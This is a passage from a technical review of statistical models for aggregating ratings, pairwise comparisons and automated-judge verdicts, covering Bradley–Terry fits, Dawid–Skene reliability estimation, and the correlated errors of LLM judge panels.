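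*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that connecting all the systems through comparisons does not guarantee finite score estimates. If system A has won every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes up, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. For these estimates to be finite and unique, a chain of wins must lead from every system to every other, a condition that goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. A prior distribution that favours moderate scores keeps the estimates finite even when this condition fails. But if no comparisons connect two groups of systems, the prior alone determines how far apart the groups are.

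Scores are more precise when comparisons connect the systems well. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the comparison graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire of resistance 1. The error in the estimated score difference between two systems then depends mainly on the resistance between them, and also on how well the whole network is connected. For evenly matched systems, the variance of that difference is about four times the resistance. Suppose A and B have been compared 100 times, B and C have been compared 100 times, and A and C have never been compared. The resistance from A to C is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, which gives a standard error of 0.28. Adding 100 direct comparisons between A and C would cut the standard error to 0.16.

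Sparse links between groups of systems limit precision the most. If only ten comparisons join two large groups, the standard error of the score difference between a system in one and a system in the other is at least 0.63, even with a million comparisons inside each group. This can happen when a leaderboard adds a batch of new systems and mostly compares them with one another.

### Reward-rational choice

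The general form of this construction comes from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to treat everything a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and the person picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward, or latent score, of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β multiplying the difference.

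The formula helps identify options that nobody listed. A person who switches a robot off could also have done nothing, so the act is a comparison between stopping now and carrying on as planned. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and blame as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected. A thumbs-down for a chat assistant can be read the same way. If users come to expect more as assistants improve, the same answer will get fewer approvals, and a model with a fixed cutoff would wrongly lower its estimate of the answer's quality.

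Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each signal, assuming the signals are independent given the reward. They also note that the choice of feedback is informative. For example, someone who hits the off switch has decided against a gentle correction, and this information is lost if the likelihood is conditioned on the form of feedback.

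### When it pays to mix ratings and comparisons

SCoRa, which Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Benefits of Diversity*, also turns ratings into comparisons. Its opponent is an imaginary item whose score s₀ the model learns from the data. A comparison between b and c has a result r, which can be graded, and a rating of a has a value t:

P(r) ∝ f(r) exp(r(s_b − s_c)), and P(t) ∝ g(t) exp(t(s_a − s₀)).

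Here f is the distribution of results between two equally good items, and g is the distribution of ratings for an item at the threshold. If r can only be +½ or −½, and both are equally likely when the items are equally good, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A normal prior on the scores and on s₀ guarantees that only one set of estimates fits best. In the basic model all ratings share one threshold, so sources that differ in strictness would need separate thresholds.

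Fageot and colleagues prove two properties that complicated preference models can lack. The first is monotonicity. Changing a comparison in item b's favour never reduces b's estimated lead over item c, and raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to the threshold. The second is a limit on the influence of any one judgement. If judgements have a maximum size, adding, removing or changing one can move the scores by no more than a fixed amount, which shrinks as the prior gets tighter. This protects against a few bad votes, but a thousand coordinated votes could still move the scores by up to a thousand times that amount.

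Mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit in their first experiment. They simulated 100 items, gave ratings and comparisons the same cost, and chose what to judge at random. Comparisons alone, ratings alone and an even mixture recovered the scores about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Using both ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone after three changes to the task. Each comparison used several times as much of the budget as a rating, the accuracy measure gave exponentially more weight to the best items, and the ratings were collected first so that the comparisons could focus on items that looked good. In the most striking case, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well. The ratings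 identify the likely best items but can't rank them reliably, so the comparisons are used to do that.

This is a sensible plan for choosing the best of many responses, but the gain may not be as large with people, because all the data were synthetic and the budget in that case would have paid for 1,000 independent ratings of each item. Someone who only needs to know which of two systems wins more often has little reason to expect a similar benefit.

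### Four kinds of feedback in one neural network

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the joint likelihood to neural networks. Its model learns a reward function for an agent in simulated control tasks from four kinds of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons follow Bradley–Terry and ratings follow the ordered logit. The model assumes that an expert giving demonstrations is exponentially more likely to take actions with higher long-run value, and that a supervisor becomes more likely to stop the agent as its recent mistakes add up.

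The network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each situation. Training maximises

Σ E[ln P(feedback | R, Q)] − λ_KL · KL(q ‖ prior) + λ_TD · (consistency of R and Q),

where the sum runs over the kinds of feedback, R is a reward drawn from the network's distribution q, and Q is a second network's estimate of long-run value. The first term rewards explaining the feedback. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that stray from the prior. The third keeps the two networks in agreement, since an action's reward should equal its long-run value minus the discounted value of what follows.

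Baur and colleagues say this removes the need to balance the kinds of feedback by hand, which is mostly right, though they still tune the two λs. A strict joint likelihood would add up every judgement, but the objective as printed averages within each kind of feedback before adding the kinds together, so one demonstration gets as much total weight as 64 comparisons.

The results below use a scale on which 0 is a random agent and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward.

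| Task | Best single kind of feedback | All four, fitted jointly | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 59.9 |

The joint fit beat averaging on all four tasks. Its lead over single kinds of feedback is less impressive, because it learned from the data for all four kinds. When Baur and colleagues held the total at 64 pieces of feedback on the grids, the full mixture scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3, while comparisons alone scored 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5. Demonstrations combined with ratings scored much higher on the first two grids, at 99.1 and 88.2, so a well-chosen pair of feedback types can work better than a mixture of all four.

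Joint fitting also gave some protection against a wrong likelihood. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the full model kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were much less reliable than it assumed. With unreliable demonstrations, it kept only 38% and 50% on the two grids. Overestimating a source's reliability can therefore still spoil the result, as Ghosal and colleagues warned. Apart from these differences in reliability, the simulated feedback came from the same formulas that the model assumes, so the test was easier than one with human feedback would be.

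### Why not train separate models and average them?

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback. It used squared error to train the models for ratings and Bradley–Terry for those trained on comparisons. It then averaged the models' outputs, either equally or with more weight on models with lower uncertainty. The average matched the best single kind of feedback on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes did worse.

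Baur and colleagues attribute the weakness of averaging partly to mismatched scales. Suppose a model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 scores response X 3 points above response Y, while a model trained on comparisons scores Y 1 point above X. The average favours X by 1 point. If the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, X's lead in the first model shrinks to 0.33 and the average favours Y. Weighting the models by certainty doesn't settle which scale is right. A joint fit avoids the problem because it estimates the cutoffs that tie the ratings to the same score as the comparisons.

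Separate models still have practical advantages. A developer can add a source without retraining the other models, and can easily see where the models disagree. A joint fit combines conflicting judgements into a compromise score, which hides the disagreement unless someone compares each source's judgements with the fit's predictions for that source.

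## Estimating how reliable each source is

A joint fit works well only if its estimate of each source's reliability is roughly right. The right answers are seldom known, so it is usually impossible to measure reliability by checking a source's judgements against them. Doctors have the same problem when they disagree about a diagnosis that no test can confirm, and medical statisticians found a solution in the 1970s. If several people judge the same items and make their mistakes independently, the pattern of agreement among them shows how often each is wrong.

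### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) solve this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Each item belongs to one of several classes, such as pass and fail, but nobody observes which. The model has two sets of unknown parameters. The prevalence π_k is the share of items in class k. Each source j also has an error matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the source reports class l when the true class is k. With two classes, this matrix contains the true and false positive rates from the first section.

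If the sources err independently once the true class is given, Bayes' rule turns their judgements of an item into a probability for each class:

P(class k | judgements) = π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_j) / Σ_m π_m Π_j θ_j(m, y_j),

where y_j is the judgement of source j. Suppose three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 vote yes, no and no, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the truth is yes, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If it is no, they have probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability of yes is therefore 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72, even though the majority voted no. In terms of log-odds, each vote has the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the source's accuracy. The weights here are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the two weaker sources together cannot outweigh the strong one.

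This calculation needs the error rates, and counting errors needs the true classes. Dawid and Skene got around the circle with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Guess the class of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how common each class is and how often each source errs.
3. Put these rates into Bayes' rule to get new class probabilities for every item.
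4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. An item with a 0.72 probability of yes now counts as 0.72 of a yes and 0.28 of a no.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) contains data that make the loop easy to follow. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung's lining. At least two of them saw it in 76 men, or 4.5%. If the majority was right, the first radiologist missed 11 of these 76 cases, or 14.5%. With these starting rates, Bayes' rule gives each of the 23 men whom only the first radiologist marked positive about an 11% probability of having the condition. Counting such men as fractions of a case raises the prevalence to 4.7% and the first radiologist's miss rate to 17.4%. Further rounds move these estimates towards their maximum-likelihood values of 5.4%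 and 23.5%.

The majority vote overstated the radiologists' accuracy because when two of them missed an illness, the man was counted as healthy and their misses were not counted as errors. The corrected rate is still imprecise, with a standard error of 11 points, because so few of the men were ill. An analyst who applies the method to rare failures of an AI system should expect similarly imprecise estimates.

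Dawid and Skene called the algorithm slow but sure. It never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that it often stops at a local maximum. Because an inaccurate majority vote is a poor starting point, they recommend starting from accuracies calculated directly from the agreements between sources.

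### How agreement reveals accuracy

That calculation is simplest for yes-or-no items when half the true answers are yes and each source is equally accurate on both kinds. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a source that never errs. The agreement between two sources is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. Sources with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 agree when both are right (63% of items) or both are wrong (3%). Their agreement is therefore 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, which equals the product of their values of a, 0.8 × 0.4.

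*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves that the agreement between two sources is always the product of their a values when their errors are independent given the truth. With votes and the truth coded as +1 or −1, a is the average of a source's vote times the truth. When these terms are multiplied for two sources, the truth is squared and becomes 1, leaving only the product of the two votes, which anyone can observe.

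With three sources there are three such products. If the observed agreements are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, then

a₁a₂ = 0.32, a₁a₃ = 0.16, a₂a₃ = 0.08.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8. Then a₂ = 0.4 and a₃ = 0.2, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

The agreement between two sources gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. An agreement of 0.32 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, but also 0.82 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.66. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers for this reason. Walter and Irwig also arrive at three, by counting unknowns and frequencies. In the general model, R sources have 2R + 1 unknowns (two error rates each, plus the prevalence), and the data provide 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. Two sources therefore give three frequencies for five unknowns, and three sources give seven frequencies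 for seven unknowns.

With three sources, the model has as many unknowns as the data has independent frequencies, so it can usually fit the data exactly even if its assumptions are wrong. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that their radiologists' results would also fit a model in which the first and third radiologists' errors are correlated. A fourth source gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which makes it possible to test the model's fit. Shared errors matter most for automated judges, as the next section explains.

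The three equations also don't determine the sign of each a. Reversing all the signs changes none of the products, so a panel that is right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time produces the same agreements as a panel that is wrong that often. Only an outside assumption can rule out the second panel. *Embroid* (2023) assumes that every source does better than chance, which makes the solution unique, while Parisi and colleagues assume this of most sources. If all the agreements are positive, assuming that one source, such as the human experts, does better than chance is enough, because the others must then have the same sign.

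Parisi and colleagues also show what happens when yes and no are not equally common. The covariance between two sources' votes is then

(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²),

where π_i is now the source's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and b is the share of yes items minus the share of no items. If 90% of responses deserve a pass, b is 0.8 and every covariance shrinks to 36% of its balanced value. An analyst who overlooked this would estimate the a's above at 0.48, 0.24 and 0.12. All three sources would look too weak, though their order would be right. Comparisons avoid the problem if the order of the two answers is random, because the first answer is then the better one half the time.

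The estimate can also be imprecise, because the formula divides by an agreement that may be close to zero. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the agreement of 0.08 between the two weaker sources runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. With the other two agreements held fixed, a₁ then ranges from 0.6 to an impossible 1.7. Fu and colleagues reduce the noise by repeating the calculation for every group of three sources and taking the mean or median. Several weak sources can therefore be enough to estimate how good a strong one is, but only with many items.

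### Two ways to be unreliable in a comparison

Dawid and Skene's model treats each item separately. When sources compare systems, a vote on A against B also bears on A against C, so it makes sense to put reliability inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that a source follows the formula but flips its answer with some probability f:

P(source picks A) = (1 − f) σ(s_A − s_B) + f σ(s_B − s_A).

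Flipping a quarter of all answers has the same effect as answering half of them at random, so flipping answers is a natural way to model a crowd worker who often clicks without reading.

The alternative is a discrimination model, in which each source k has its own value of the multiplier β from the previous section, here written γ_k:

P(source k picks A) = σ(γ_k (s_A − s_B)).

A source with a low γ detects large differences in quality but misses small ones. The table compares a source that flips a quarter of its answers with one whose γ is 0.5.

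| Score gap | Picks the better system: no flips, γ = 1 | Flips 25% of answers | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 92% |

The careless source and the blunt one are indistinguishable on close pairs, but on easy pairs the careless source still makes mistakes while the blunt one rarely does. A few comparisons that include an obviously bad answer would therefore show which model suits a source. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that automated judges seldom answer randomly or maliciously and differ mostly in how fine a distinction they can make. That is plausible for capable models. For crowd workers, the flipping model also limits how much one careless vote for a terrible answer can distort the scores.

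In the discrimination model, a vote provides γ²p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the score gap, where p is the probability that the source picks A. Near a tie, p is about 0.5 for every source, so a vote provides about 0.25 units if the source has γ = 1 and 0.0625 if it has γ = 0.5. The source with γ = 0.5 needs four times as many votes to provide the same information, because its votes lean half as far from 50–50 for the same small gap, and detecting half the lean takes four times as many votes. When the gap is 3, a vote from this source provides 0.83 times as much information as a vote from the source with γ = 1, which almost always picks the higher-scoring option, so its votes provide little information about the gap's size.

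These rates hold only for unbiased sources, and bias can easily look like sharpness in the fitted model. In the example from the first section, people preferred A to B 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41) and the judge did so 70% of the time (0.85). A discrimination model fits both numbers perfectly by giving the judge a γ about 2.1 times as high as people's. If the analyst sets people's γ to 1, the estimated gap stays at 0.41 regardless of the judge's 10,000 votes. With more than two systems, the judge's votes do help determine the relative sizes of the gaps. Fixing people's γ at 1 is still sensible, because the score gaps then predict human votes directly.

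### Ranking systems with a panel of automated judges

Xu and colleagues fit the scores and the γ's together by maximum likelihood. They prove that unlimited data would determine both, apart from two conventions, as long as at least two systems differ in quality. If all systems were equal, every judge would split 50–50, and the data could not show which judges were more reliable. The first convention is the usual one that fixes the level of the scores. The second makes the logarithms of the γ's sum to zero, because rescaling all the scores could otherwise be offset by rescaling all the γ's. Xu and colleagues also require every γ to be positive, which is the "better than chance" assumption again, because reversing the signs of all the scores and all the γ's would fit equally well.

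Two judges are enough because each votes many times on the same pair of systems. The ratio of their log-odds on a pair equals the ratio of their γ values, as in the earlier check on whether experts and a crowd share a scale. This ratio compares only how strongly the two judges favor one system over the other. Xu and colleagues note that γ measures sharpness relative to the fitted ranking, not objective correctness.

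They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as votes accumulate, with approximately normal errors, which makes confidence intervals possible. The proof assumes that votes are independent and that any judge may be assigned any pair. In simulations with 500 datasets per setting, the 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from a plain Bradley–Terry fit contained them less often, and more data made this worse because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

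The evidence from real judges is encouraging but limited. Ten automated judges ranked 20 older systems from Arena's data. When the judges were weighted equally, their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.970 with the ranking from human votes, and fitted weights raised this to 0.996. The fitted weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matches the human consensus of the time. However, its lead over the runner-up was 0.003, far smaller than the intervals, which were more than 0.4 wide.

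Xu and colleagues report that weighting made the intervals in this test 5% narrower on average (0.264 compared with 0.278). But it also shrank the range of the scores from 1.93 to 1.31, so the weighted intervals are wider relative to that range (20% compared with 14%). They may still represent the uncertainty more accurately, given how the unweighted intervals performed in the simulations.

Another test used six weak judges and two strong ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference was the weighted model's own fit to the full data, which favours that model. The estimated γ's ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. Near a tie, it would take almost 6,000 votes from the distilled model to match one from Kimi. The two judges that Xu and colleagues had classed as strong beforehand,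 Kimi and moonshot-v1-128k, received the highest γ's. Both come from Moonshot AI, so some of their agreement may reflect shared tendencies.

### Using the judges' probabilities

A language model that compares two answers also gives a probability for each verdict, which a bare vote leaves out. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities in a model called BT-σ. It divides the score gap by a number σ_k for each judge, so 1/σ_k plays the role of γ_k. A judge that gives A a 70% chance counts as 0.7 of a vote for A and 0.3 of a vote for B. Qian and colleagues first average each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, which cancels a constant preference for the first position. The method needs each judge's internal probabilities, so they used only models with public weights.

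The main test had eight small models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The figures below are rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over four qualities (including coherence and relevance), on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Data used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | probabilities | 45.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | votes | 47.3 |
| BT-σ applied to votes | votes | 48.3 |
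| Crowd-BT | votes | 48.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | probabilities | 49.4 |
| BT-σ | probabilities | 50.5 |

Crowd-BT and BT-σ perform equally well when both use plain votes, although Qian and colleagues conclude that Crowd-BT's way of modelling reliability brings limited gains. BT-σ's lead comes from using probabilities, which adds about two points, while modelling reliability in either way adds about one. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 50.4 by itself, so the whole panel barely improved on it. But a developer without human ratings would not have known which judge was best, which is a good reason to fit the panel anyway.

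In a second test, on replies in conversations, BT-σ improved the average correlation from 58.5 to 59.8, and the version for votes reached 60.2. The judges contradicted themselves more often on this task. Qian and colleagues suggest that in such cases the size of a judge's probabilities is mostly noise, while the direction still carries information.

They also checked what the fitted reliabilities, 1/σ_k, measure. A judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has produced a cycle, and no set of scores can fit all three preferences. On the summaries, 1/σ_k had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human ratings. Both figures are rough because there were only eight judges, but they suggest that 1/σ_k mainly measures consistency, and reflects accuracy only to the extent that consistent judges are accurate. A judge that always picks the longer summary, for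 example, never produces a cycle, so BT-σ would rate such judges highly if they made up most of the panel. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method without human labels could tell such a majority from a correct one.

### Sources with only a few judgements

Crowd workers and users often judge only a handful of items, which is too few to estimate each person's error rate. If a worker's first five answers are all correct, the maximum-likelihood estimate of their accuracy is 100%, and the weight ln(p / (1 − p)) is infinite. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) points out this defect in Dawid and Skene's own results, where some estimated error probabilities were exactly 0 or 1. The data came from anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery.

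A prior distribution prevents extreme estimates based on only a few answers. By default, the software of Pullin and colleagues starts each source with the equivalent of eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct. A worker who gets five out of five answers right then has an estimated accuracy of (4.8 + 5) / 13 = 75%, instead of 100%. For a worker with 480 correct answers out of 500, the prior only lowers the estimate from 96% to 95%.

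A hierarchical prior goes further and learns from the whole group what a typical source is like. Suppose a large crowd turns out to have an average accuracy of 80%, with a spread among workers that makes the prior worth 20 ratings. The worker with five correct answers out of five now gets (16 + 5) / 25 = 84%, and one with two out of five gets 72%. A third worker, with 90 correct out of 200, gets 48%, because 200 answers are enough to show that this person is no better than a coin. (The true answers are known in this example. In a real fit, the class probabilities from Bayes' rule take their place.)

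Statisticians call this partial pooling. It lies between estimating every source separately and assuming that all sources are equally good. The less the sources differ in the data, the more it pulls their estimates together. The same method works for discrimination, with a normal distribution for the logarithm of γ. Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, applied partial pooling to crowd workers who judged whether documents were relevant to a search, with separate priors for how often they recognised relevant and irrelevant documents.

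Pooling makes sense only among sources that we expect to be similar before we see the data. Experts, crowd workers and automated judges should each have their own group average, or the larger groups will pull the estimates for the smaller ones towards their own level. A bell-shaped prior also fits badly if the crowd includes both careful workers and people who click at random, because it overestimates the random clickers' reliability until they have answered many items. Automated judges usually provide enough verdicts to estimate their overall reliability without pooling, but estimates for a particular topic or language may still need it.

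Meta has used models of this kind in production. Nguyen et al. (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, let a labeller's accuracy depend on context, so that a person can be reliable on some content but not on other content. A more recent system, Maven, combines expert and crowd labels to measure how well a model performs on yes-or-no tasks. According to *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026), Maven's hierarchical model gives estimates with less bias than crowd labels alone and less variance than expert labels alone. The researchers tested it on simulated and real data, and Meta uses it to measure models in production.

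The main weakness of learning from agreement is that the "truth" is whatever the sources have in common. A few expert labels tie it to the judgement the developer cares about, and a later section shows how to use them to remove a judge's bias. Walter and Irwig warn that treating the experts as perfect distorts the error rates of everyone else. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a crowd worker 80%, with independent errors, they agree on 74% of yes-or-no items, so a worker marked against the expert would seem to be only 74% accurate.

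### Whether to drop weak judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against keeping only the best few judges once their reliabilities are known. In theory, an extra judge can never make the best possible forecast worse, since the forecaster can ignore it. A judge that is right only 30% of the time helps as much as one that is right 70% of the time, because its weight, ln(0.3 / 0.7), is negative and reverses its votes. Only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time adds nothing. All this assumes that the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known.

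Li tested the argument on four sets of comparisons with known right answers, using panels of 38 to 174 judges. Dropping judges was clearly better on the two sets for which Li gives detailed results, when the weights were based on each judge's accuracy on half the items and not corrected further. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the whole panel of 38 was right 73.9% of the time, and the best three judges were right 80.3% of the time. The weights treat the judges as independent, so many weak judges that make similar errors can outvote the good ones.

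Li then added a calibration step, which uses the known answers to adjust the panel's combined probability. Li scored the results by log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.69 for a constant 50%. With this step, the full panel of 38 judges had a loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.019 for the best five judges, and 0.006 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.013 for the best five. The full panel also had a lower loss than the best three and the best five on the other two sets. The only smaller panel with a lower loss than the full panel was the best ten judges on LLMBar, and the difference was small.

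These losses are suspiciously low. Each wrong call has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of calls were wrong. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26%. Adjusting a single combined probability should not remove nearly all of a panel's errors. It could do so if the right answer nearly always had the same label in the data, because the calibration step could then learn that label and make little use of the judges. This would also explain why even a simple majority vote, right on 70.4% of the pairs, had a loss of only 0.023 after calibration. The small differences between panels are therefore poor evidence about which judges to keep.

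The theoretical argument still favours down-weighting over dropping when there are enough human labels to estimate the weights. Li makes exceptions for judges whose verdicts often cannot be read and for those that are reliably below chance. The second exception departs from the theory, which would reverse such a judge's votes, but it is prudent when labels are scarce. With 75 labels, the standard error of a judge's accuracy is about six points, so a judge that scores 45% may be slightly better than chance, and reversing its votes could do harm. Giving it a weight near zero sacrifices almost no accuracy. With no labels, a discrimination model can reduce the influence of noisy judges, but the JudgeBench result before calibration is a reason to prefer a few good judges of different origin to a long list of weak ones.

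## When automated judges make the same mistakes

The calculation that gets accuracy from agreement assumes that sources err independently. Automated judges often don't, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Take the three sources from the previous section, with true accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and suppose that sources 2 and 3 both have a weakness for long answers. Their accuracies stay the same, but they now make more of their mistakes on the same items, and the agreement between them rises from 0.08 to 0.30. Their agreements with source 1 are still 0.32 and 0.16, so the formula gives

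a₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.17.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Correct weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The estimates now rate the best source as mediocre and raise their ratings of the other two because those two agree with each other. If source 1 votes yes and the others vote no, these estimates put the probability of yes at 12%, but the true probability is 77%. The true probability was 72% when the errors were independent. It is higher now because two no votes that share a cause are weaker evidence than two separate ones.

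A small overlap in errors is enough to cause this damage. The errors of sources 2 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.25, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items.

As with the three radiologists, three sources are too few to reveal shared errors, and a fourth helps only partly. If the fourth is independent and 80% accurate, the estimate for source 1 is 0.90 when calculated with sources 2 and 4 or with sources 3 and 4, but 0.71 when calculated with sources 2 and 3. The mismatch shows that some sources share errors, but not which ones, because the same votes would also fit a panel in which sources 1 and 4 share errors and sources 2 and 3 are independent. Identifying them takes more independent sources or some human labels.

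### The effective number of votes

Shared mistakes remain a problem even when every judge's true accuracy is known. Suppose ten copies of a judge that is right 70% of the time vote no, and one independent source that is right 90% of the time votes yes. Applying Bayes' rule as if all the votes were independent gives a 99.8% probability of no. But the ten copies are really one piece of evidence, so the probability of yes is 79%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this failure, in which a model that assumes independence assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong label despite using the right accuracy for each judge. The paper proposes models that include the dependence between pairs of judges. One of them still adds up weighted votes but gives less weight to judges that repeat each other.

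A simple formula from survey sampling measures how much a panel repeats itself. If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, then averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Nine judges with ρ = 0.44 count as 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which here is 2.3.

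### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ on a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests came from ChaosNLI, a collection of short reasoning questions with 100 human labels each. In two of them (MNLI and SNLI), the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the more likely of two explanations. The majority human label counted as the right answer. The fourth test used pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. Each test had 1,000 items.

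| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The third row comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected 0.02%.

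Some of this overlap is expected, since any set of judges will tend to fail together on hard questions. Kohli accounted for this by simulating easy, medium and hard items separately, using human disagreement to measure difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the MNLI gap, or 13.5% when divided into ten levels. Still, 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were among the third on which people disagreed most, so some of those "errors" are defensible readings. RewardBench is better evidence because its answers are less open to dispute, and it had the highest correlation of the four.

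Changing the prompt made no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.46. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped either. Pairs from the same developer were only 0.05 more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers.

Other ways of combining the votes improved little on a simple majority. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the majority on MNLI. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any test. Weights based on the correlations themselves raised RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, probably because they fitted chance features of the sample. Kohli reports that, excluding this unstable method, no method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's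 accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

The effective number describes a panel whose members have equal weights, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting could extract a third vote from such a panel. On SNLI, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight closes 46% of the gap. Finding the best judge requires human labels, as did setting the accuracy weights.

### How common shared errors are

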